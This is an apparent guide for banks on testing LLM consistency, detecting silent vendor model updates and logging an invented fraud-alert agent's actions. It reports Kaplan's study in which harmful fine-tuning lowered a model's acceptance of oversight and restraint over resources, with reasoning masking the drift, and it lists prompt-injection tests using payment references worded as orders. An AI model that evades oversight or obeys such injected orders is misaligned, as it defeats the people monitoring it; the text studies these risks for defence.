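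Their first measure is edit distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one output into the other. They divide it by the length of the longer output and count two outputs as identical only if the result is zero. The second measure, factual drift, disregards wording and registers a difference only if the outputs cite different sources or contain figures that differ by more than 5%, a tolerance modelled on accounting practice. "Losses were $5 million" and "The bank lost $5 million" have a large edit distance but no factual drift.

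| Model | Parameters | Questions on annual reports | Client messages | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 8 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | Over 40 billion (the study's estimate) | 56% | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

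The table shows the share of identical outputs at temperature zero. At a temperature of 0.2, the share on the annual reports fell to 56% for Qwen and 88% for Granite. On database queries, every model except GPT-OSS-120B stayed at 100%. Khatchadourian and Franco recommended models with 7–8 billion parameters for all regulated tasks. They classed GPT-OSS-120B as non-compliant and attributed its inconsistency to the architecture of models that size.

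Sixteen runs are enough to show that GPT-OSS-120B was less consistent than the two small models in this set-up. Its 12.5% is 2 runs out of 16, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 36%, and chance would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 tries. But 16 runs can't show that the small models are perfectly consistent, because the interval for those models goes down to 80.6%. A model that gave a different output one time in ten would still pass 16 runs in a row almost a fifth of the time, yet a bank that screens thousands of alerts would soon see the exceptions.

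The conclusion about size is much weaker, because it relies on one very large model that also differs from the small ones in other ways. GPT-OSS-120B is a mixture-of-experts model, which according to OpenAI's *gpt oss* sends each token through 4 of 128 specialised components. It also reasons before it answers, so it writes more text and a small difference has more chances to affect the output. Its serving software matters too, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis updated its scores for this model after the companies hosting it fixed their set-ups (Willison, 2025). Granite's output did not vary on the same IBM cloud, so the cloud as a whole is not the cause, but IBM may have served the two models differently.

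Other experiments count against size as the cause. Thinking Machines Lab made a model nearly twice as large as GPT-OSS-120B fully repeatable by changing only the serving software. The model whose accuracy varied with the hardware had only 7 billion parameters. IBM Client Engineering's *Research Papers*, the project's own page, puts the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in the 100% class. But in the compliance-alert runs reported in *Replayable Financial Agents*, the same model reached the same recorded decision in all eight tries on only 86% of cases. The tasks differ, but an agent that triages alerts is much closer to what the invented bank uses. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian declines to rank architectures from his older records because the models ran with different providers, settings and numbers of repeats.

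A bank should therefore measure repeatability in its own deployment rather than infer it from the model's size. Khatchadourian and Franco point out that repeatability is not the same as accuracy. An agent that closes the same alert about a real fraud in 16 out of 16 runs is consistent, but it is wrong every time.

### Checking the test before trusting it

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a good method for measuring variation. It treats a behavioural test like a laboratory scale. Before trusting a scale, people weigh the same object twice, weigh something of known weight, and state the smallest difference the scale can show. The paper is about a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, accept being stopped or modified, and decline resources it does not need, but the method would work just as well for missed alerts.

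A null test compares two samples from the same unchanged system, like weighing the same object twice. The true difference is zero, so any observed difference is noise. Kaplan ran this test on 40 versions and set-ups of his models. On the questions about self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 2 of the 40 pairs, which is the number expected by chance.

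Kaplan deliberately made models worse to check whether the test could detect a known change. He fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The comparison model had the same extra training with only correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from that of the training. The test detected the change in Qwen3.5-9B, which, with its reasoning switched on, declined unneeded resources 97% of the time after training on the correct advice and 84.5% after training on the harmful advice.

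When a comparison finds nothing, Kaplan reports how large a change it could have missed. When three-quarters of the training set was harmful and reasoning was on, the model's self-interest score stayed within 3 points of the comparison model's. That is more useful than "no change" because a reader can decide whether 3 points would matter.

The changes were also concentrated in a few tendencies. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven tendencies fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But willingness to decline unneeded resources fell by about 18 points, and acceptance of oversight fell by about 16, though the evidence for the second drop was only borderline. Picking the largest of several noisy results exaggerates them, so Kaplan wrote new questions for both tendencies, and the first drop shrank to 12 points. A bank that tracks only one overall accuracy figure could likewise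 overlook a shift in the agent's misses towards newly opened accounts.

Kaplan's most surprising finding is that reasoning before answering can hide a change that training has made to a model. The model trained on three-quarters harmful advice scored only 1.2 points below the comparison model with reasoning on, but 30 points below with it off. Measurements of its internal state had moved steadily with the share of harmful data, so the training had changed the model, and reasoning kept the change out of its answers. In a separate run, just 256 tokens of reasoning cut the drop from 21 points to 5. With full reasoning, the change became visible only when harmful answers made up 90% of the data.

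Kaplan offers several explanations. The harmful examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also allow the original safety training to take effect again. Whichever explanation is right, a baseline recorded with reasoning on is a poor guide to how the same model behaves with it off, and companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. The baseline record should include the reasoning setting, and where a bank can control that setting, testing with reasoning both on and off is worth the extra cost.

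Kaplan tested only two open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, in chat rather than as agents, and he caused the drift himself instead of testing a vendor's updates. The study is good evidence that null tests and known doses work, but much weaker evidence about what a vendor's update would do to a larger model, or whether reasoning would hide the change.

### Fifteen more missed alerts

The invented bank's model risk staff keep 1,000 fixed test alerts, all of which the agent should pass on. Before the update it missed 20, and now it misses 35. The simplest analysis treats the two results as independent samples. The combined miss rate is 55 out of 2,000, or 2.75%, so the standard error of the difference between the rates is

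√(0.0275 × 0.9725 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0073.

The observed difference is 0.015, or about 2.05 standard errors. The p-value is about 0.04, meaning that if nothing had changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would turn up in about 4% of such comparisons.

This analysis wastes information, because the agent saw the same alerts both times. Staff can instead pair each alert's two outcomes.

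| | Missed after the update | Passed on after the update |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed before** | 10 | 10 |
| **Passed on before** | 25 | 955 |

The 965 alerts with the same outcome both times are no help in deciding whether the agent got better or worse. The evidence is in the other 35. If nothing had changed, each of them would be as likely to move one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

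(25 − 10)² / (25 + 10) = 225 / 35 ≈ 6.4.

That corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01, or 0.017 with an exact calculation. Pairing gives stronger evidence from the same two test runs.

Both calculations assume that the alerts vary independently, which a null test can check. Suppose the staff had run the test set ten times before the update, and any two runs typically disagreed on 16 alerts, about 8 in each direction. If those disagreements are independent, the net difference between two runs should have a standard deviation of √16, or 4 misses. If the old runs do differ by about that much, a rise of 15 is far outside the normal range. The total of 35 changed outcomes, more than twice the usual 16, also suggests that the agent has changed.

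But suppose the old runs often differed by 12 or 14 misses, because many borderline alerts change outcome together on busy days. Then 15 is barely unusual, and the p-value of 0.01 is misleading. Kaplan may have seen this when the same unmodified model scored up to about 3 points differently on different copies of the server. The differences disappeared when he excluded replies that took no position, so they may not have been real. Still, a shift of even 1 point would be 10 misses on the bank's test.

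The baseline runs need to cover different days and hours. The bank has to collect them while the system is behaving normally, because after an unannounced update it may be unable to sample the old model. If the vendor still serves the old version under a pinned name, the bank can run the two versions side by side instead.

The null test also shows how large a change must be for the bank's test to detect it reliably. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, which a test would detect 80% of the time. With a standard deviation of 4 misses, that is about 11 misses. The test would fail to detect a 50% increase, from 20 misses to 30, about three times in ten. To halve the detectable change in the miss rate, the bank would need four times as many alerts. If the agent misses 22 alerts next month, the 90% interval around that rise of 2 runs from about −5 to +9, so the bank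 should report that any rise is probably below 9 in 1,000, rather than that nothing has changed.

### Twenty measures a week

The bank will want to track other measures besides missed alerts, such as refusals, answer length, tool calls and misses by type of payment. If it tests twenty such measures every week and treats p < 0.05 as an alarm, it will get an average of 20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm a week even when nothing is wrong. If the measures are independent, there will be at least one false alarm in 64% of weeks.

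If the rise in misses was one of twenty measures, chance alone could easily produce a p-value as low as the bank's 0.04 somewhere in the list in an ordinary week. Chance would produce a value of 0.01 or lower in about 18% of weeks.

The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of measures. This lowers the threshold to 0.0025, which the bank's result doesn't meet. False alarms fall to about one week in twenty, but the test also misses more real changes, and the reduction in false alarms doesn't justify that when a missed change means undetected fraud. The bank could instead keep the 5% threshold for missed alerts and apply a stricter one to the other nineteen measures, but only if it names missed alerts as its main measure before seeing which measure moved.

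The invented bank's best response is to run the test again. Rerunning 1,000 alerts takes little effort compared with an investigation, and a chance result will usually disappear. If the bank requires a second significant result in the same direction, twenty measures produce a false alarm about once in 40 weeks. Rerunning works only if the baseline is the average of many runs. If the 20 misses came from a single lucky run, every rerun will look worse by comparison, and the false alarm will repeat.

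### Changed behaviour and lost ability

A statistically solid change can still have an innocent explanation. For example, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. They gave each version 50 easy programming problems and sent the answers straight to a website that runs and checks code. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

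Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the study showed a change in behaviour but not a loss of capability. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. These marks display well in a chat window but stop the code from running. Chen and colleagues' revised paper supports this. With the extra text removed, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The model had become better at the problems, but a program that relied on its output would have broken.

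The dispute over mathematics is less one-sided. The first version of the study asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, but used only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 non-primes and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed the opposite. They concluded that neither version could really identify primes, so no ability had been lost. Chen and colleagues then used an equal mix of primes and non-primes, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. The choice of non-primes probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5. The March version could recognise these easy cases. The June version mostly answered without working through any steps, although it was instructed to do so.

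In the same study, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June. As a null test, the researchers ran each version twice. The two runs differed on only 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the 27% was a real change. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about 4 points, but 12% of its answers changed because the new version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. A bank that compared only the two averages would underestimate how much had changed.

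The staff should read the agent's full output on the 25 newly missed alerts to find out whether it has lost an ability or only changed its format. The agent may have written "refer to an investigator" where it used to write "escalate", and the bank's software may treat any phrase it doesn't recognise as a decision to close. The difference doesn't matter to the bank's customers, since the fraud gets through either way, but it affects who can fix the problem. The bank can often handle a new format itself with a small change to its software, while a lost ability is a matter for the vendor.

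Such faults are easy to overlook. The software in Khatchadourian's older experiments filled in a default decision whenever it couldn't find one in the model's output, and the logs did not mark where it had done so. In Garcia-Lorite and Merino's borrower test, some answers began with "High risk" and then corrected themselves to medium. One of their wordings scored 100% when they read the whole answer and less when they read only the first line. The bank can check for this only if it has kept the full text of the agent's answers from before and after the update, because a log of final decisions shows the same entry, "closed", in both cases.

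## Testing whether the vendor's model has changed

The invented bank's test alerts pass through every layer of the agent, so a rise from 20 misses to 35 shows that the agent has changed, but not that the vendor changed the model. To test the model separately, staff can send fixed requests straight to its endpoint (the address at which software reaches a hosted model), without the bank's instructions, documents and tools. If the answers differ from earlier ones by more than they did in a null test, something has changed behind the endpoint. If the bank buys access through an intermediary, the change could be in the intermediary's software rather than the vendor's model.

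### What can change behind the same name

A vendor can retrain a model, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. It can also keep the weights but store them less precisely, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly alters its output. Vendors often add hidden instructions to each request, and editing these can suddenly change the model's behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which the Grok chatbot on X ran with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

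Safety filters check what goes into the model and what comes out, and the vendor can replace them separately from the model. Routing software decides which servers and which version of the model receive a request. It can go wrong, as it did during Anthropic's serving faults in 2025. The vendor can also move the model to different hardware.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) divides such changes into version drift, where the vendor serves the same model differently, and product drift, where the same model name leads to a different model. Vendors usually publish a date for product drift. For example, according to Google's changelog, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October 2026. Vendors usually don't publish a date for version drift, but Anthropic did when it relaunched Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with unchanged weights and a new safety filter.

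### What a pinned version promises

A vendor's model name can be an alias, which points to whichever version the vendor currently prefers, or a pinned name, which is supposed to keep pointing to the same version.

A model's behaviour can change greatly while its alias stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examined how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. One AI model played the user in 20-turn conversations, and another graded the chatbot's replies for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back, and harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing the delusion. In August 2025, ChatGPT's gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, the model under the same name showed roughly the opposite ratio. The August results came from an earlier benchmark, but an older model scored about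 the same on both occasions, so the test set-up is unlikely to explain the change.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety testing is close to useless if the model can change the next day. This experiment does not support such a broad conclusion because, as Kaplan points out, the vendor can direct the model name it used to updated versions. The change was also an improvement. But a bank that approved the model in August would have been running a very different one by October.

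Pinned versions are more stable, though they can still change. Facchini read the public documentation of five vendors and one hosting company on 29 October 2026. Four of the six offered pinned versions. Only Anthropic promised without restrictions that the model itself would stay the same, and its promise did not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI's documentation says that its infrastructure changes a few times a year, which can alter the same model's output.

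There is some evidence that pinned versions change in practice. Facchini asked a pinned version of GPT-4.1 to decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name, gender and university, sending the same 5,400 requests in September 2025 and September 2026. The model's preference for graduates of elite universities shrank by about a fifth, and its preference for French names over white American ones disappeared. A joint test of nine such effects gave a p-value of 0.005, although no single effect passed the strictest test. A repeat five weeks later showed no detectable difference from the second run, so ordinary variation is unlikely to explain the change. The main weakness is that Facchini did not record which version answered in 2025.

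*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a similar change in another pinned model between June and August. One component of the model's bias halved while a related one stayed the same, and the model began refusing two veterinary questions.

Vendors also retire pinned versions. The table shows the notice periods that Facchini found.

| Company | Stated notice for generally available models | Recent practice |
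|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants | Announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down the pinned GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027 |
| Google | None for stable versions | Gave 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Mistral | 6 months | Gave 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Will not retire Claude Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027 |
| Together AI, which hosts other companies' models | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for redirects | Removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from its shared service on 14 May 2026 |

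OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice that their policies state. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. The notice periods appear in documentation that the vendors can edit, rather than in contracts. Google's redirect may be the hardest for a bank to handle, because it came only eight weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash was released and nothing in the model's responses revealed it. A bank therefore has to read the changelogs and run its own tests.

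### Comparing samples of text

The most widely applicable tests need only the text that a model returns. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a reference model and the same number from the endpoint being tested. They counted how often two answers to the same prompt had the same token in the same position. If answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source, the models probably differ. A tester can estimate how large a difference in match rates chance could produce by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and recalculating the difference each time.

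In simulations, the test typically detected altered models 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had published. The models are now old, but the result shows that hosting companies were altering models, deliberately or by mistake, and that an outsider could detect it for less than a dollar per audit.

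Llama's weights are public, so the researchers had an independent reference. The invented bank has no copy of its vendor's model, so it can compare today's answers only with ones it saved earlier. It therefore can't use the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which ranks each answer among many from a local copy of the model. That test needs only one answer per prompt from the vendor and works with ordinary questions, which a dishonest host would struggle to recognise and treat differently. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) had earlier compared simple features of the text, such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. That approach needs no local copy, but each comparison used a large body of generated text.

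### Tracking probabilities

Some endpoints return log-probabilities with the text. These are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens, and they show how close the alternatives came to being picked, which the text alone does not. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token back and record these values. They repeat this several times, average each token's log-probability and compare the averages with earlier ones. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference across tokens. To estimate how large a difference chance could produce, they shuffle the samples between the earlier and later sets.

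The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, one small adjustment to the model's weights based on one example. It is less sensitive to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the model much less. Hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

The main drawback is limited access to log-probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned them. Vendors can also restrict the method unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter, which made one-token requests impossible there.

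In a live trial, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 involved models with public weights, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. The trial therefore detected shifts in the outputs without establishing what the companies had done.

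### Border inputs, step by step

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, achieve similar sensitivity without log-probabilities. They look for border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. The procedure has five steps:

1. Send many very short prompts to the endpoint, three times each, at the lowest temperature it allows, and look only at the first token of each answer.
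2. Keep the prompts that produced more than one first token. These are the border inputs.
3. Send five of them 50 times each, and record which tokens come back and how often.
4. Later, send the same five prompts three times each.
5. Compare the new tokens with the recorded ones. If a prompt used to produce two different tokens and now produces only one, the model has probably changed.

Near-ties are sensitive because of how temperature works. A model gives every token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. If two tokens are far ahead of the rest and the first leads the second by *d*, the probability of the first at temperature *T* is

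1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)).

At an exact tie, *d* is zero and each token has a 50% chance. Suppose an update raises the first token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises only to 50.25%, and a tester would need more than 600,000 answers from before the update and as many from after it to detect the change reliably. At a temperature of 0.001, its probability rises to 99.995%, so a few answers are enough. But if the first token's score had already been 2 higher than the second's, the model would have picked it practically every time at this temperature, even before the update, and the test would not detect the update.

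Chauvin and colleagues prove the general result that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for a tied prompt and shrinks to zero for any other. Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but the researchers found many. They attribute this to rounding and to the small variations that servers introduce.

Three answers per prompt is a small sample, so one prompt would often raise a false alarm. If an unchanged model picks evenly between two tokens, all three answers will be the same a quarter of the time. This would happen on all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000, since (1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024. In practice, the researchers average the total variation distance over the five prompts, which also allows for uneven splits.

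They tested the method on nine small open models that they had altered by known amounts. The score was the chance that the test rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Border inputs scored 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best version of Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.61 at about that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88, which is the basis for the claimed 30-fold saving. Either sum is small for a bank with a few vendor models, so the saving matters more to a researcher or regulator who monitors hundreds of endpoints. The method's sensitivity is more useful to the bank, as it still scored 0.87 when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning.

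The researchers then searched 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 prompts, and on 78% with more prompts and some extra spending on models that reason before answering. A separate, smaller trial of live monitoring checked 53 endpoints from an earlier list once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of these: the company had replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different one twice the size. Both trials left out expensive models, so they provide little evidence about the ones a bank might choose for its most important work.

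A bank using this method has to search for new border inputs after each real change to the model, because border inputs found for one model rarely work for another.

### False alarms and delay

Testing every day produces false alarms, just as tracking many measures does. With a threshold of p < 0.05, an unchanged model would trigger about 18 false alarms a year.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that deals with this by accumulating evidence. Most of the researchers work at Project VAIL, which runs a public monitoring service based on the method. Their software sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents the text. Together, these lists are the endpoint's fingerprint. Every few hours the software takes a new fingerprint and measures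 its energy distance from the baseline fingerprint. This is twice the average distance between answers in different fingerprints, minus the average distance between answers within each of the two. If nothing has changed, the energy distance is zero apart from sampling noise.

The software turns each comparison into a p-value and combines the p-values using e-values, which are measures of evidence that average at most 1 when nothing has changed. In a simple version, the bank starts with an imaginary £1, repeatedly bets that the model has changed, and multiplies its money by each new e-value. If the model hasn't changed and every bet is fair given the earlier results, the chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 1%, however often the bank checks. The bank can therefore raise an alarm at £100 without deciding in advance how many tests to run.

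In controlled tests, the method detected changes of model, version, serving software and numerical precision at the next fingerprint. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 hourly fingerprints. Changes that produce weaker evidence take longer to detect, and a bank can shorten the wait only by collecting more data or accepting more false alarms.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats detecting a change in a model as a standard quality-control problem, in which an alarm goes off when a running statistic passes a threshold. Suppose the invented bank runs its 1,000 test alerts every night. The agent misses 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and an update raises the average to 23. The table compares three rules, assuming that the results are independent and normally distributed.

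| Rule for raising an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in noticing the update |
|---|---|---|
| More than 26 misses in one night | 44 nights | 6 nights |
| More than 29 misses in one night | 2 years | 44 nights |
| Running total above 15 | 2.5 years | 10 nights |

For the running total, staff add each night's misses and subtract 21.5, but never let the total fall below zero. An ordinary night usually lowers the total, while a small lasting increase in misses raises it. The running total has the fewest false alarms of the three rules and detects a modest change much faster than the 29-miss rule. A sudden jump to 35 misses would trigger either of the other rules on the first night, so the bank could reasonably combine a running total with a high one-night limit.

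### Models that reason first or fix the temperature

To use border inputs, the tester must be able to set a very low temperature and see the first token the model writes. Some recent models do not allow this. According to Facchini, Claude Fable 5.1 does not accept a temperature setting, and users cannot switch off the reasoning in Gemini 3.7 Flash or 3.8 Flash. If an endpoint shows the model's reasoning, the test can use the first word of the reasoning instead, at extra cost. If the endpoint hides the reasoning, the method fails, as Chauvin and colleagues found with two models on Amazon's cloud.

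A bank can still compare samples of text or take fingerprints at whatever temperature the vendor has set. These methods should work in principle, but Leshin and colleagues ran their controlled tests on small open models, so there is little evidence of how well the methods detect subtle changes in a large reasoning model.

The amount of reasoning can also change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* covers a pinned model whose June version reasoned before 59% of its answers. Later, at the maximum effort setting, the model reasoned before all of them but produced only about 80% as much reasoning in total. A bank should therefore log how many reasoning tokens the model uses, if the vendor reports the number. Kaplan's advice to test with reasoning on and off also applies, where the vendor allows it.

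### From a detected change to a decision

The bank cannot tell from any of these tests whether a change matters. When Gao and colleagues compared hosting companies on programming problems, the measured distance between two endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in the gap in their accuracy. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. That switch may not matter to a fraud team. Another host, DeepInfra, triggered an alarm at nearly every fingerprint in November 2025, too often for a bank to investigate each alarm.

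Chauvin and colleagues reply that any systematic change can affect a customer's results, so vendors should disclose all of them. This is a good argument for disclosure, but a weak reason to interrupt fraud investigators every time an alarm goes off.

There can be a problem even when a test raises no alarm. A new safety filter that blocks discussion of scams would not affect the model's reply to the letter "x", and a test that checks only the first token of a reply might not detect that the model had started to write shorter answers.

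The bank therefore needs a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that shows whether a new version still does the bank's own work properly. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose organising the suite by risk, setting a pass mark for each risk, and adding a gate that blocks an update until it meets all of them. Separate pass marks prevent an improvement in one area from hiding a failure in another. The invented bank's suite might look like this:

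| Risk | Test | Condition for adopting the update |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fraud | 4,000 past alerts that the agent should pass on | No more than 100 misses |
| A gap that criminals could exploit | The alerts in that set that involve newly opened accounts | No clear rise in the miss rate |
| Unreadable output | Every answer in the suite | The bank's software reads all of them correctly |
| Unapproved data access | The agent's database queries during the suite | None outside the approved list |
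| Refusals | 200 scam emails that investigators need explained | No clear rise in refusals |
| Manipulation | Payment references worded as orders to the agent | The agent obeys none of them |

Pass marks are hard to set because, with a fixed number of test cases, a limit that rejects fewer good versions also passes more bad ones. Only adding test cases can reduce both errors. With only 1,000 alerts and a limit of 20 misses, the bank would reject a new version with the accepted 2% miss rate almost half the time by chance. With a limit of 30, it would reject that version only about 1% of the time, but it would pass a version with a 3% miss rate more than half the time. With 4,000 alerts and a limit of 100, it would still reject the 2% version only about 1% of the time, and it would pass the 3% version less than 4% of the time.

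Coverage is another unsolved problem, because a suite can find only the failures that somebody thought to test for. Chishti and colleagues wrote 25 prompts by hand and tried them on seven Claude models. Code for logins and databases was mostly stable from one version to the next, while structured data output often changed. One database function passed its tests one day and failed them the next, which they take as a sign that the vendor made an unannounced change. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary variation could also explain the difference.

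A gate is most needed when a new version makes different judgements from the old one. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared how two versions of Claude Opus reviewed the same research papers. Under one set of instructions, Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of them and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. When the instructions said that about 30% of submissions are accepted, the figures were 92% and 12%. Other wordings narrowed the gap, but never to less than 43 percentage points. A bank therefore can't assume that its developers can reverse such a change by rewriting the prompt.

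A gate can hold back an update only if the old version is still available. If the vendor changes the model behind an alias, or the serving software behind a pinned version, the bank finds out afterwards and needs a fallback. Xie suggests options such as human review or suspending a feature. The invented bank could stop the agent from closing alerts and send them all to investigators. This would be slow and expensive, but the agent could no longer let fraud through by wrongly closing an alert.

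The sensitive tests are most useful for deciding when to run the suite. The bank can check border inputs or fingerprints every day and run the full suite whenever they show a change. It should also run the suite on a schedule, perhaps weekly, to catch changes that the daily test misses. The daily test also shows when the change happened. If the invented bank had run one, it could have told the vendor which day the model's output shifted, rather than which month the fraud losses rose.

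### Staying on the old version

If updates are so risky, a bank might prefer to stay on a pinned version for as long as the vendor offers it. The bank has already validated that version, its developers wrote their instructions for it, and investigators know its typical mistakes. A newer model may be better on average but worse at screening payment alerts, and a bank whose current agent works well has little reason to accept that risk.

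A bank that stays on a pinned model may miss security fixes. Vendors retrain models partly to resist new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and a pinned model doesn't receive that training. Vendors can still update the safety filters around it, but these may not stop every attack. Criminals also have longer to learn which payment references fool an old version. The bank also forgoes other improvements, which the ChatGPT experiment shows can be large.

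The other drawback is that the vendor will eventually retire the model, forcing the bank to switch. A bank that waits for the retirement notice may have only two or three months to test a replacement, rewrite its instructions and get approval. If the replacement fails the test suite near the deadline, the bank will have to either use it anyway or go without the agent.

On balance, a bank should pin its model versions but start testing each successor as soon as it is released. Customers who learned in October 2026 that OpenAI would retire the pinned GPT-4.1 had three months to switch models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Facchini treats as GPT-4.1's successor, had been available since 9 July, so a bank that started testing it then would have had six months.

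## Watching what the system does inside the bank

A bank can keep the same model version for a year and still suffer unintended consequences. An administrator may widen the agent's permissions, a colleague may edit a procedure document, or criminals may find a kind of payment that the agent has always misjudged. Tests of the model would detect none of these. The bank therefore also has to monitor what the agent reads, does and costs, whether or not the model has changed.

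There is no settled method for monitoring what an AI system does inside a bank. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance. It draws on a literature review and three workshops that NIST held with practitioners in 2025.

### What to record

To reconstruct an action, an investigator needs to know what the model received, what the agent did and whose authority it used. *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, part of a framework from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, calls for records detailed enough for regulators and for forensic analysis after an incident. A complete record of one run of the invented payment-alert agent might contain the following.

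| Record | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier and time | Run 58213, Tuesday 09:42 | Links entries in different systems |
| Model version and settings | The version name in the vendor's response; reasoning on | Helps to date a vendor's update |
| Prompt | Version 14 of the bank's instructions, and the alert | Shows what the bank asked for |
| Retrieved documents | Two procedures with their version numbers, and the payment reference | Reveals an edited procedure or a planted order |
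| Tool calls and arguments | A search for all customers at one address | Shows exactly what the agent did |
| Identity | The agent's own service account | Shows which permissions allowed it |
| Approvals | None needed | Shows whether a person accepted the action |
| Result | Six customer records; alert closed | Shows the effect |

Aldridge and Krawciw want banks to log the vendor's model name and version with every request, so that staff can trace a sudden drop in performance to an update instead of blaming new fraud patterns. But if the vendor changes the model behind an alias, the name in the log stays the same, and the bank needs its daily tests of the model to find the date of the change.

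Staff can easily leave out the run identifier, which is hard to add later. The agent's software, the customer database and the network equipment each keep their own log, and iason, a consultancy that summarised the NIST report, lists fragmented logging among the main difficulties. If forty runs are using the same account at once, the database's log shows that the account read six records at 09:42 but not which alert led to it. Staff can solve this by having the agent's software attach the run identifier to every tool call.

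FINOS also wants a record of the agent's reasoning. This is worth keeping where the vendor supplies it, but a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its decision. The tool calls are better evidence if separate software logs them where the agent's account cannot alter them.

Storing complete records for an agent like this one costs very little. If it handles 2,000 alerts a day and each run involves 20,000 tokens, or about 80 kilobytes of text, a year of records comes to about 58 gigabytes. Software for searching logs usually costs much more per gigabyte than storage does, and a coding agent that works for hours can produce far more text per task.

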